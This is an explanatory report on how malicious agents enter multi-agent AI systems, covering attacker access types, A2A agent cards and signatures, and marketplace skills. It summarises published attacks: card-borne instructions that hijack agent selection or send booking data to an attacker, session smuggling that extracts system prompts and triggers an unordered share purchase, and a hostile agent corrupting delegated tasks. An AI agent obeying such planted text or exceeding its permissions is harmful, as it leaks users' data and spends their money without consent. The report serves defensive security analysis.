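# How a malicious agent could enter a multi-agent AI system

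## What a malicious team member is, and what an attacker must control to place one

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to complete a shared task. Each agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions and any new input, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. A malicious agent is a member of the team whose messages or actions serve an attacker. Researchers have put malicious agents into experimental teams many times and measured the damage. But how an attacker would get one into a team that a company runs depends on what the attacker can write to, publish or break into.

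### How a team divides its work

Many teams are coordinated by an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, chooses which agents do the parts and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in a released product, the Claude assistant's research feature. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it to memory, then creates subagents, typically three to five at once. It tells each one what to find, how to format the report, which tools and sources to use and where its task ends. The subagents search separately and report back. The lead agent combines their findings, creates more subagents if something is missing, and passes everything to a final agent that adds citations. This system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word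 fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat.

The difference between a planner agent and a coder agent is mostly text. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes each member as a language model, a set of tools and a system prompt, the standing instructions that set an agent's role and load before any task. Members may run on different models, and a team often keeps a shared memory of messages and past results. A message from another member reaches an agent as more text to read, and He and colleagues write that most existing frameworks let agents act on such messages without verifying them. The two frameworks they cite for this date from 2023, so a current product may do better, but only if its developers added the check.

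A team's layout determines how widely one member's messages spread. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a round robin, where agents take turns in a fixed order, from a team under a central orchestrator. It treats an orchestrator that works with a shared ledger of plans and results, as in Microsoft's Magentic-One, as a further case. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes broadcast messaging from peer-to-peer messaging, in which agents write to one another directly.

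Suppose a firm uses a team of five agents to process its supplier invoices. The orchestrator receives each day's invoices and assigns the work. A document reader opens the emails and PDF files and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. A payment checker compares these details with the firm's purchase orders and, if they match, queues the payment for release. A coding agent writes and repairs the scripts that convert file formats and reconcile the accounts. The firm wrote the system prompts for these four agents. The fifth, a supplier-verification agent, is run by an outside company, and the firm has never seen its system prompt. The orchestrator contacts this agent over the network to check whether a bank account belongs to a given supplier.

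This team is invented, but it is similar to those researchers test. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attacks a six-agent team that analyses US company filings. The team has an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output.

### Which member counts as malicious

A document cannot be a malicious agent, but hidden instructions in it can turn an agent that reads it into one. An invoice containing such instructions does nothing until the document reader opens it, and it cannot reply to messages or choose when to act. If the document reader follows the instructions, it becomes a malicious agent because its messages to the rest of the team now serve whoever wrote the invoice.

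A malicious tool is closer to a malicious team member. A tool runs when an agent calls it and returns a value, and a malicious one returns a false value or does something extra. The difference between a tool and a team member can be small in practice. If the verification company offered only a lookup that returned "match" or "no match", that service would be a tool. A service that accepts a task in ordinary language, asks for more details and replies with advice is a team member, and it can influence the other agents in ways that a yes-or-no answer can't.

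The definition also requires an attacker. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes "rogue agents" on its list of risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines them as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives the example of an incident at the coding platform Replit, which it attributes to misalignment and self-directed action. An agent that goes wrong on its own may do just as much damage, but nobody had to place it, so the question of what an attacker must control doesn't apply.

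Some malicious agents are hostile on entry and others turn later. The supplier-verification agent would be hostile on entry if a fraudster had set up the company behind it. It would have turned later if the company were honest but someone had broken into its servers after the agent joined. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) classifies the first case as agent injection and the second as agent compromise, with a separate category for impersonation, where an attacker's agent poses as a legitimate one. Vetting at admission can catch a member that was hostile from the start, but not one that turned afterwards, because its vendor, contract and credentials are all still genuine.

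Practitioners seem to worry more about turned agents than planted ones. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan of Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) lists the failure modes he considers more immediate challenges. They include agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and the bypassing of human approval, but not the planting of a new rogue agent.

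### What a seat in the team allows

Suppose the supplier-verification agent serves an attacker. Its simplest attack is to send a false result. When the orchestrator asks about a bank account, the agent confirms an account that the attacker owns. The reply arrives in the expected format from the expected sender, and the payment checker has no way to verify bank accounts itself, which is why the firm hired the verification company.

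A malicious agent can also stall the team. Anthropic reports that its lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish, so a single slow subagent can block the entire system. If an invoice team worked the same way, a malicious verifier could hold up every payment by not responding. He and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may induce others to hand over confidential data that it has no tool to reach itself. For example, the verifier could ask for a supplier's last twelve invoices "to complete the check", which would look like ordinary cooperation.

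A malicious member can rewrite or drop tasks only if they pass through it. A malicious orchestrator could tell the payment checker to skip the purchase-order comparison for one supplier, or never consult the verifier. A malicious document reader has a weaker version of this power, since the other agents get the invoice's contents only from its report. If the team keeps a shared ledger, a malicious member could also add misleading entries to it. *SentinelAgent*, by He and colleagues, describes such entries spoiling later decisions without setting off any immediate alarm.

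Being on the team does not by itself let an agent call another member's tools, read messages meant for others, change another member's system prompt or release a payment. The malicious verifier cannot move money itself, so it has to get the payment checker to do it. The payment checker may refuse, or a person may look at the queue first.

These limits hold only as far as the software enforces them. *SentinelAgent* states, without measuring it, that real systems do not enforce authentication and authorisation for tool access. In such a team, the rule that only the payment checker can use the payment queue may exist only in a system prompt. Broadcast messaging removes another limit, because each member receives every message without having to request it.

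### The four kinds of attacker access

An entry point is where an attacker gains control of a member's behaviour. Different people can reach different entry points, and it helps to sort these points by what the attacker must already control: content, supply, instructions or components.

**Content access** means the ability to write text that an agent will read. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the standard case, in which the attacker can write to an email, a document or a web page but controls neither the user's request nor the system prompt, and relies on the agent to fetch the planted text. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows an instruction planted in material it reads as data. *SoK* (2026) notes that the attacker need not be a user of the system. In the invoice team, every supplier has content access, and so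 does anyone who knows the address of the invoice mailbox. Content access is the easiest kind of access to get but also the least reliable, because the attack works only if the agent follows the planted instruction.

**Supply access** is the ability to offer the team an agent or a skill that it may adopt. A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions and scripts that an existing agent loads. The verification company has this access, as does anyone who writes a skill that the coding agent installs. The attacker in *MalTool* (2026) is a typical example, a developer who uploads a malicious tool to a public platform and knows the common protocols but has no access to the victim's agent or tasks. Uploading is easy, but somebody must then install the tool, and the attacker does not control that step. *MalTool* notes that a tool's name and description can mislead an agent into selecting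 it, but only after it has been installed.

**Instruction access** means the ability to write to a member's system prompt. In the invoice team, the employees who configure the four in-house agents have this access, and the verification company has full, legitimate access to its own agent's prompt. When a prompt is stored in a file, the file's permissions determine who can change it. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, inserts the contents of a configuration file into the system prompt at every call to the model, so anyone who can edit the file can change the agent's instructions. Some experiments give the attacker this access from the start. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assumes that one remote agent already contains a tampered prompt template and studies how the attack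 activates, which happens only when a part of the user's query containing a matching trigger reaches that agent.

**Component access** means control of the model, software, host or channel underneath a member. The model provider, the cloud host, the maintainers of the agent framework and the firm's own administrators all have it, as does anyone who breaks into one of them. He and colleagues give two cases: a model with a backdoor that makes it act maliciously on a trigger, and an interceptor who reads and alters messages between agents on different servers. In the invoice team, an obvious target for an interceptor is the link to the verification company, the only channel that leaves the firm. *SoK* adds control of an outside service that an agent relies on, such as the email account it uses to send reports.

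Other threat models classify attackers differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists three: an outsider who can plant content, a user with legitimate but bounded access, and a supply-chain attacker who can compromise tools, frameworks or models. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) has nearly the same three. The supply-chain class is too broad for judging a particular deployment. Publishing a skill may take no more than an account on a website, while altering a commercial model's weights takes an insider or a serious breach, so a firm that puts both in one class will misjudge at least one of them. A malicious user doesn't need a separate class here, because users have content access if they can only type requests, and instruction access if the product lets them edit an agent's instructions.

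What an attacker knows is separate from what an attacker controls. The survey treats knowledge as its own dimension, running from an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs to one who sees everything, and papers combine levels of knowledge and control freely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the prompt templates and tools but can only plant text. Similarly, someone could know every prompt in the invoice team and still be able to write only to the mailbox. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds, across 78 papers on attacks and defences, a shift from impractical white-box attacks towards more practical black-box ones. This is a welcome gain in realism about what attackers know, but a black-box attack can still start from a position that no outsider could reach.

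An attacker's access can also grow. If a supplier plants an instruction in one email and the document reader copies it into the shared memory, the supplier can then influence every agent that reads that memory.

### How good the evidence is

The evidence that an attack works can range from a police report to a thought experiment, and papers in this field do not always make clear which they rely on. Four grades of evidence cover this range. The nearest existing scale comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" label with three levels. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that readers can now filter the catalogue's website by this label.

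| Grade | What someone has done | Nearest ATLAS level |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in real attacks | An attacker used the technique in a real incident | Realized |
| Shown on a shipped product | Researchers made the attack work on a product that customers use | Demonstrated |
| Shown in a laboratory | Researchers made the attack work on a system they built or configured for the test | Feasible |
| Only assumed | A threat model or risk list names the attack, and nobody has published a test | None |

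The second row fits only loosely, because ATLAS accepts a demonstration on any "realistic" system, which need not be a product. The bottom row has no counterpart, though much of the writing about malicious agents belongs there. Microsoft describes the 2025 version of its taxonomy as largely forward-looking and based on interviews, threat modelling and early operational experience.

Catalogues also differ in what they include. MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue for conventional computer intrusions, excludes techniques that are hypothetical or have been seen only in a lab. ATLAS includes laboratory results and labels them, so an entry is evidence that a technique has been used in a real attack only if it is labelled that way. In the OWASP launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe their ten risks as "not theoretical" and name a case for six of them. Insecure communication between agents,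 the risk most directly relevant to a malicious team member, is one of the four without a case.

For laboratory results there is a further trap. Write $A$ for the event that the attacker obtains the access an attack needs, and $S$ for the event that the attack then succeeds. The risk from that route is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(A) \times P(S \mid A).$$

An experiment measures the second factor. When experimenters put the hostile text in place themselves, they set the first factor to one, so repeating the experiment cannot show how likely placement is in a real attack. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) states that its tests of poisoned skills begin with the compromised skill already present. Success rates from such tests measure only what happens after installation.

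Some made-up numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose that a hostile system prompt in the payment checker diverts money nine times out of ten, and that one firm in ten thousand loses control of that prompt in a given year. A firm's yearly risk is then $0.9 \times 0.0001$, or about one in eleven thousand. Now suppose that a planted instruction in an invoice works only one time in a hundred, but that the attacker can send two hundred invoices. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one works would be $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. The real figure would be lower, because a model that doesn't follow one planted instruction probably won't follow near copies of it. Even so, the invoice attack may well be the greater risk, despite its far lower success rate per attempt.

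The success rate depends heavily on where the experimenters insert the attack. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a team of two agents, a planner and an executor, worked on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and the researchers injected hostile text at one of three points. When the text arrived with the user's task, the attack succeeded in 87 to 92% of cases. When it arrived with the planner's instructions to the executor, the rate fell to between 0 and 11%. When it was injected after the executor had finished, the rate was about 96%. The exact values deserve some caution, because at two of the three points the published figures for the attacker's two goals are identical to the second decimal, which would be surprising in separate runs. The researchers did not examine whether an outsider could write at any of these points. In the invoice team, the instructions from orchestrator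 to payment checker never leave the firm's own systems.

Reporting practices also raise the published success rates. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* prepared 50 texts for each of 14 attacks, revised the ones that failed in early rounds, ran everything on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate of the three. This is a reasonable way to find out how well the attacks can work once an attacker has reached the agent, but the result is a poor estimate, and wasn't intended as one, of what a typical attacker would achieve against a typical team.

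### Persona injection

Laboratories usually create a hostile member by persona injection, which means writing a harmful character or goal into one agent's instructions and then letting the team work. The PsySafe framework, for example, does this with dark personality traits. The method requires only one text field and no break-in, other laboratories can repeat it, and the experimenter can move the hostile role from the coder to the planner and compare the damage. But it assumes the attacker already has instruction access. He and colleagues discuss this attack as the hijacking of an agent's profile, by which they mean its system prompt. They argue that it has become more feasible now that agents with different owners can join one team through A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that lets agents find and call one another. Their examples are weak authentication of profiles and the injection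 of fake credentials. Those attacks falsify what an agent tells others about itself, which A2A keeps in a file called the Agent Card, but they don't change any agent's system prompt. They may let an outside agent into the team, and that agent's owner did write its prompt. Persona injection could therefore be a fair model of an outside agent, but it is a poor model of an attack on the firm's own payment checker, whose prompt an outsider has no obvious way to edit.

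## Third-party agents reached through interoperability protocols

Google published A2A in April 2025 so that agents built by different companies could pass work to one another, and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The caller gets a description of that agent, a task number and progress reports, but nothing about its model, tools, memory or internal plan. The invoice team's orchestrator therefore has no way to inspect the supplier-verification agent it uses.

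### From an address to an answer

Before an orchestrator can consider an agent, it needs the agent's address. Providers publish their Agent Cards at the same path on every domain, so the orchestrator can find a card once it has the domain. The protocol doesn't specify which domains to check. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes a process in which the user submits one or more addresses along with the task. The addresses may come from known domains, a curated registry or a configuration file. A2A has no standard registry, so a firm with many agents has to build or buy its own index, as Ghumare points out in the guide's second part.

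Whoever controls the list of agent addresses decides which agents can enter the system. If a developer entered a single address by hand, an attacker can get an agent in only by deceiving the developer or taking over the domain. If the orchestrator accepts addresses from users or searches an open registry, an attacker may need only a domain name and a plausible description.

The orchestrator then downloads the card. Version 1.0 defines fourteen fields, eight of them required. Most hold structured values such as a version number or the accepted file formats, but the name, description, skills and provider fields contain ordinary language. The provider writes all of this text, including each skill's description and any sample requests for it.

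When the orchestrator places these free-text fields in its model's context, an outsider's text enters the team for the first time. The model that assigns the work receives this text before anyone has hired the provider, so anyone whose card the orchestrator reads has content access, even if their agent never joins.

The orchestrator now has to choose an agent for the task. A2A has no formal way to express what a skill does, so developers either have a model match tasks to agents or write their own routing table. If a model does the matching, the wording of an agent's card may determine which agent it picks, whereas a fixed table removes that influence. Ghumare describes the sample requests in a card as closer to product copy than to documentation. If the orchestrator picks the outsider's agent, that agent becomes part of the system.

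The card also lists the provider's endpoints in order of preference, and the orchestrator sends the task to the first one it can communicate with. This sends the firm's data outside its own systems. The verification company needs at least a supplier's name and account number, but the orchestrator might attach the whole invoice. Because the destination comes from the card, an attacker can receive the task by copying a trusted card and changing only the endpoint. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, calls this shadowing.

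The remote agent usually responds by opening a task, which can finish, fail, or pause to request more input or authorisation. By default, the orchestrator's call waits until one of these happens, so a remote agent can delay the orchestrator by keeping the task running. Finished work comes back as text, files or structured data for the orchestrator's model to read. When the task pauses, the remote agent also sends text explaining what it needs and the orchestrator answers, an exchange that may repeat many times before the work is done.

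To guard against one abuse of these pauses, the specification states that a request for authorisation doesn't itself authorise anything and that credentials should travel through a separate channel. Otherwise, every agent in a chain of delegations could read them as they passed along it.

### What a signature proves

A2A relies on ordinary web safeguards, which don't check whether an agent is honest. HTTPS encrypts the connection and ties it to a domain, which stops someone on the network from reading or altering messages. Authentication is optional, and the authentication methods listed in an agent's card specify how callers must identify themselves to the provider. They mainly protect the verification company from impostor clients and do less to protect the firm from an impostor verifier.

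A signed card only lets the client check that the card is the one its publisher wrote. The signature field appeared in version 0.3, in July 2025, and version 1.0 standardized the procedure. The publisher first rewrites the card in a canonical form, with a set order of fields and standard spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The publisher then signs those bytes with a private key. The client rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received, obtains the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if any character of the content has changed.

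Providers don't have to sign their cards, however, and the specification only recommends that clients verify them, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from the software vendor API7. *Card signing*, a documentation page for the open-source agent framework AG2, describes a client that checks every card it takes in, including those from a registry or a local cache, once a developer turns verification on.

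A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text. Suppose a fraudster registers a domain, creates a key and signs a card for a supplier-verification service. Every check passes because the fraudster did publish the card, even though its description of the service is false. Ghumare therefore tells developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

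Once a firm has made that decision, signatures help. If the firm keeps the verification company's public key on file, a shadow card from another publisher will fail the check, as will a card that an intruder swaps on the company's web server without stealing the private key. The second protection is lost if the client fetches the public key from the same server each time, since the intruder could replace both the key and the card. Ghumare's sample code puts the key file on the agent's own domain, which is convenient but leaves this gap unless the client remembers earlier keys.

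No signature covers what the agent does after the call. The verification company or an intruder could rewrite the agent's system prompt, and the signed card would remain valid.

A signed card can mislead even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten manipulations in three groups. One group is meant to get the agent selected, by giving the orchestrator direct instructions, making unsupported claims of quality or asking an automated checker for a favourable verdict. Another misdescribes the agent's abilities. A provider may advertise skills that look harmless individually but are dangerous in combination, or give a weather assistant the ability to move cryptocurrency. The third group hides or disguises any of this from inspection. Detecting these manipulations requires checking what the text means. When the researchers gave nine language models that job,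 the models caught between 34% and 97% of the planted manipulations.

### Three demonstrations

Three security companies have shown what a hostile A2A agent could do to the agent that calls it. Each used demonstration agents in a test setting, and each test began with the hostile agent or its card already accessible to the victim.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a test of how an orchestrator selects agents. A consultant in the company's SpiderLabs team set up an orchestrator and four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth, RogueAgent, had an agent card that claimed it was good at everything and included an instruction always to pick it. When the consultant asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the model's written reasoning identified the currency converter as the directly relevant agent, but went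 back and forth and ended by choosing RogueAgent.

The demonstration consisted of one query to a model that LevelBlue doesn't name. The malicious agent's card contained both a boast and an instruction, so the result can't show which one influenced the model, and LevelBlue doesn't report a comparison run with an honest fourth card. The demonstration also fetches cards from a path that A2A dropped in July 2025, which suggests that the model was an early one, and current models may be harder to fool. One question about exchange rates is not enough to support the post's larger claim that such an agent could win every task.

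LevelBlue assumed that the attacker had already broken into one of the team's agents, perhaps through its operating system, or could add a new agent to the orchestrator's list. An attacker who has broken into an agent can exaggerate its abilities on its agent card to draw more tasks to it. For example, a compromised weather agent would normally receive only questions about the weather, but with an inflated card it might also receive tasks that involve payments or customer records.

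An agent card can influence more than which agent the orchestrator selects. *Agent Card Poisoning*, from the network-testing company Keysight, simulates a hotel booking. The orchestrator had tools to fetch web pages, send data to web addresses, run Python code and delegate tasks. It downloaded the remote agents' cards in advance, and one card's description contained hostile instructions. A user then submitted a booking with a name, travel dates and payment card details. The orchestrator's model read this request together with all the stored agent cards and planned two actions. The orchestrator first sent the booking data to an address the attacker controlled, then delegated the booking as normal.

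A hostile booking agent that is chosen for the task would probably receive most of these details anyway. The poisoned card matters more if the orchestrator picks another agent. The model sees every stored card, so a rejected agent's card could perhaps do the same damage, though Keysight doesn't report that case. Keysight also gives no success rate, and it has a commercial interest because its CyPerf product includes this attack in its tests.

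Keysight assumed that the orchestrator had already accepted the card into its store. The attack also depended on the orchestrator's tool for sending data to any web address. An orchestrator that could only delegate tasks to the agents on its list could not have carried out the card's instruction.

*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes agent session smuggling, a technique that begins only after the client has called the hostile agent. Unit 42 tested it with a financial assistant that served the user and a hostile research assistant that supplied market news. In the first test, the user asked for an investment portfolio and then for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the second request to the research assistant. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions.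 The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation.

In the second test, the research assistant sent additional processing requirements before it returned the news summary, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had never ordered. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from the first attack.

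The user would probably have noticed nothing, because a production chatbot usually shows only the final answer, although the developer's interface displayed every exchange between the two agents. Unit 42 argues that a hostile agent is more dangerous than a hostile document because it can adapt to each reply and build trust. That is plausible, but Unit 42 didn't compare an attack through conversation with one that uses a single planted instruction, and it published a log of each attack without a success rate.

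Unit 42 also says that its work reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself, since any protocol that carries a continuing conversation between agents would have the same problem. MCP is less exposed to this attack because its servers generally handle each call separately and don't run on a language model, so they can't easily adapt from one turn to the next. Their descriptions can still mislead, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten card manipulations apply directly to MCP.

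Unit 42 writes that an adversary "needs only to convince a victim agent to connect to a malicious peer", and calls this a low barrier. But its tests start after the connection exists, so they don't cover this step. The barrier could be high for a firm with a fixed list of vetted partners.

A firm can also limit what an attacker could do through a connection by dividing powers between agents. The financial assistant could both talk to the outsider and buy shares, two powers that the invoice team gives to separate agents.

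### When independent agents delegate to one another

Each of these demonstrations has one client and one hostile agent. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the damage in a team with no orchestrator. They used AgentNet, a research system that does not run on A2A. Its agents also hand work to agents with different operators, which is the feature that makes A2A risky. Nobody in AgentNet sees the whole plan. An agent that receives a task does the part it can, chooses another agent based on its advertised abilities, and passes on the rest with the results so far.

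Each team had four agents running on one model, either gpt-6.1-sol, which is proprietary, or Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public. The tasks came from HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve a task alone. After 20 practice tasks, each team worked through 20 new ones five times, and the researchers made one randomly chosen agent hostile in each run. The hostile agent could send any message, refuse work or stall, but it couldn't forge another agent's messages. Without an attacker, the gpt-6.1-sol team solved 91% of the tasks and the Qwen team solved 38%.

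Laws and colleagues report that a single malicious agent can cause up to 100% task failure, counting only runs in which the task reached that agent. The table shows results for gpt-6.1-sol on the 91 runs that the team solved without an attack. The last column is the product of the two before it, assuming that runs which never reached the malicious agent still succeeded.

| What the hostile agent did | Runs that reached it | Failures among those runs | Failures among all runs |
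|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a false answer | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| Told an honest agent to give a false answer | 73% | 86% | 63% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 71% | 46% | 33% |
| Rewrote the user's task | 69% | 100% | 69% |
| Altered the record of completed work | 74% | 43% | 32% |

An agent that delivers the final answer can obviously deliver a false one. The runs with false intermediate results are more informative, because the honest agents still reached the correct answer in more than half of them. The weaker Qwen team, however, failed in 86% of such runs.

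In a team like this one, an admitted agent does harm only if a task reaches it, so the risk formula gains a third factor:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{admitted}) \times P(\text{reached} \mid \text{admitted}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reached}).$$

Laws and colleagues measured only the last two factors. Their attacker either joined the team as a hostile agent or took over an honest one, and they didn't test how hard either would be. LevelBlue's inflated card would affect the second factor, since an agent that attracts more tasks has more chances to spoil them. The attacker in Laws and colleagues' tests did not have that advantage. AgentNet bases its ability scores on results from the practice tasks, which would be harder to fake than a description. In a team that relies on self-written cards, a hostile agent might well see more than seven tasks in ten.

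The other headline figure, 7.7 times the input tokens on gpt-6.1-sol, comes from an attack that padded the task with repeated text which every later agent had to read. Output tokens fell slightly, and the runs took only 1.3 times as long. With Qwen the figure was 1.5 times, because the padding had to be shorter to fit the model's context window. The increase therefore depends mostly on how much text the attacker adds, within the limit of that window. The longest delay, 3.2 times the normal duration, occurred in the Qwen team when the hostile agent declared itself coordinator and made the others send all their work back through it.

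The hostile agent could also obtain data by asking other agents for it. Agents on gpt-6.1-sol revealed 94% of the relevant past tasks in their memories, measured by overlap with the original text, and agents on Qwen revealed 55%. Agents on gpt-6.1-sol revealed only 1% of their system prompts, while agents on Qwen revealed 33%. The researchers think that the makers of gpt-6.1-sol trained it to keep system prompts secret. If so, that training didn't protect the agents' memories. AgentNet's published code also let each agent read its neighbours' memories directly, a feature the researchers disabled.

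Laws and colleagues also built a defence in which agents sign each handover and link it to the one before, so that an auditor can reconstruct who did what. The system's suspects included the hostile agent in 98% of attacks. Because the auditing model was told that exactly one agent was hostile, this result measures how well the system assigns blame once someone suspects an attack, but not how often it would accuse an agent in a team with no hostile agent.

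### How many outside agents there are to admit

The attacks above need a team that lets outside agents in, and the evidence on how many such teams exist is mixed. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, up from about 50 a year earlier, though an organisation can support the protocol without running any agent that outsiders can call. Microsoft and Amazon have built the protocol into their cloud platforms for agents. The announcement mentions production use in finance, insurance, supply chains and IT operations, but gives no number of deployments.

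Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched for such agents by requesting a card from each of 36.1 million domains in a March 2026 index by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about 8.6 per million domains.

Two annotators then read every card. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious, so about 9% of the cards raised some concern. The "suspicious" labels are somewhat uncertain, because the annotators initially disagreed on whether ten of the cards were benign or suspicious. Both had independently chosen "suspicious" for only 22 of the final 27. The published results don't sort these 27 by type of manipulation.

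The single malicious card belongs to emc2ai.io, and its description says that its agent should be the top recommendation for crypto agents and blockchain analytics tools. The researchers class this as ranking manipulation, an attempt to influence which agent an orchestrator chooses. The passage they quote doesn't try to steal data or trigger a payment, and some people would call it aggressive marketing to language models. One case is too few to estimate a reliable rate. Even if the 310 cards were a random sample of all cards, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are malicious would run from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

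The annotators judged only the text of the cards and did not call the agents, so a fraudulent verification service with a modest, well-written card would count as benign.

The scan also missed many agents. It could not reach private registries, agents inside company networks or cards that require a login. According to the API7 post, the A2A guidance recommends restricting access to cards that reveal sensitive capabilities or internal addresses. The researchers probed registered domains, so they probably missed cards that providers publish only on a subdomain. Their validator accepted only cards with all eight required fields of version 1.0, including the list of endpoints introduced in that version, so it would have rejected cards in the older format.

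How much this matters depends on where a team gets its addresses. The scan covers roughly the agents that an orchestrator could find by searching the open web, and there are very few of them. The invoice team got its verifier's address from a contract and a configuration file, so the number of public cards has little bearing on whether the company running that verifier is honest or well defended. For most firms today, a hostile A2A agent is probably more likely to get in through a bad choice of partner, or a break-in at a good one, than through a stranger's card that an orchestrator finds.

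None of these works documents a real attack by an agent that a team admitted through A2A. Unit 42 wrote in October 2025 that it had not observed session smuggling in the wild. The emc2ai.io card comes closest, since a real publisher exposed real orchestrators to manipulative text, but nobody has shown that any orchestrator acted on it. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a firm whose agent was misled in the way Unit 42 demonstrated might have seen only a normal answer.

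## Agents and skills from marketplaces and community repositories

Unlike an agent reached through A2A, which stays on its owner's servers, a download from a marketplace or code repository usually runs inside the firm's own system, often with the permissions of the person who installed it. What its author can do to a team of agents depends on whether the download is a complete agent, a role definition or a skill.

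A complete agent comes with its own system prompt and tools and joins the team as a new member. Its author decides everything about it except the tasks the team gives it. The custom GPTs that ChatGPT users publish in OpenAI's GPT Store come close to this, although they run on OpenAI's servers.

A role definition is a text file containing a sub-agent's system prompt, often with a short description and a list of tools. The firm's own framework supplies the model and creates the sub-agent from the file. Developers share these files for common roles such as code reviewer or tester. A firm that installs one without reading it lets a stranger write a sub-agent's system prompt, which turns the stranger's supply access into instruction access.

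A skill changes an existing member of the team rather than adding a new one. For instance, the invoice team's coding agent might load a skill that converts spreadsheets. Most of the evidence about malicious downloads concerns skills.

### What an installed skill can do

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. A skill is a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, the agent's software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If the model selects a skill for the current task based on its description, it then reads the full instructions. It opens supporting files and runs scripts only when those instructions call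 for them.

In the first stage, a line or two written by the skill's author enters the system prompt as soon as somebody installs the skill, even if the agent never uses it. In the last stage, the model sees a script's output but not its source code. A script could therefore convert the spreadsheet correctly while also copying a password file, and the agent would report success.

A skill has no permissions of its own and borrows those of the agent. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these are usually the full privileges of the local user. Li and colleagues describe the resulting gap in consent with two sets. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the actions the agent can take and $\mathcal{D}$ the actions the skill declares. A user who approves the skill has $\mathcal{D}$ in mind, but the approval covers $\mathcal{A}$, in this session and every later one. A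 malicious skill uses the actions in $\mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{D}$, which the agent can take but the skill did not declare.

A skill can list the tools it needs, but the standard doesn't require the agent's software to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the list when authorising tools, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it. A reviewer who tests a skill in Claude Code could therefore approve it on the basis of a restriction that won't apply in agents built with the kit.

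The size of $\mathcal{A}$ depends on the deployment. The same skill runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code it runs with the user's full privileges unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes. A hostile skill in the invoice team's coding agent could read the accounting files and change the scripts, but it could release a payment only if the software gave that agent access to the payment queue.

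### Publication, review and later changes

Marketplaces require little from people who publish skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three marketplaces and found that most of the skills are hosted on GitHub, while the marketplaces mainly help users search for them. ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw users, is an exception because it stores uploaded skills itself. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory ask publishers to log in with a GitHub account. Skills.sh asks for no login, and it adds a skill to its index when somebody downloads the skill using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting switched on.

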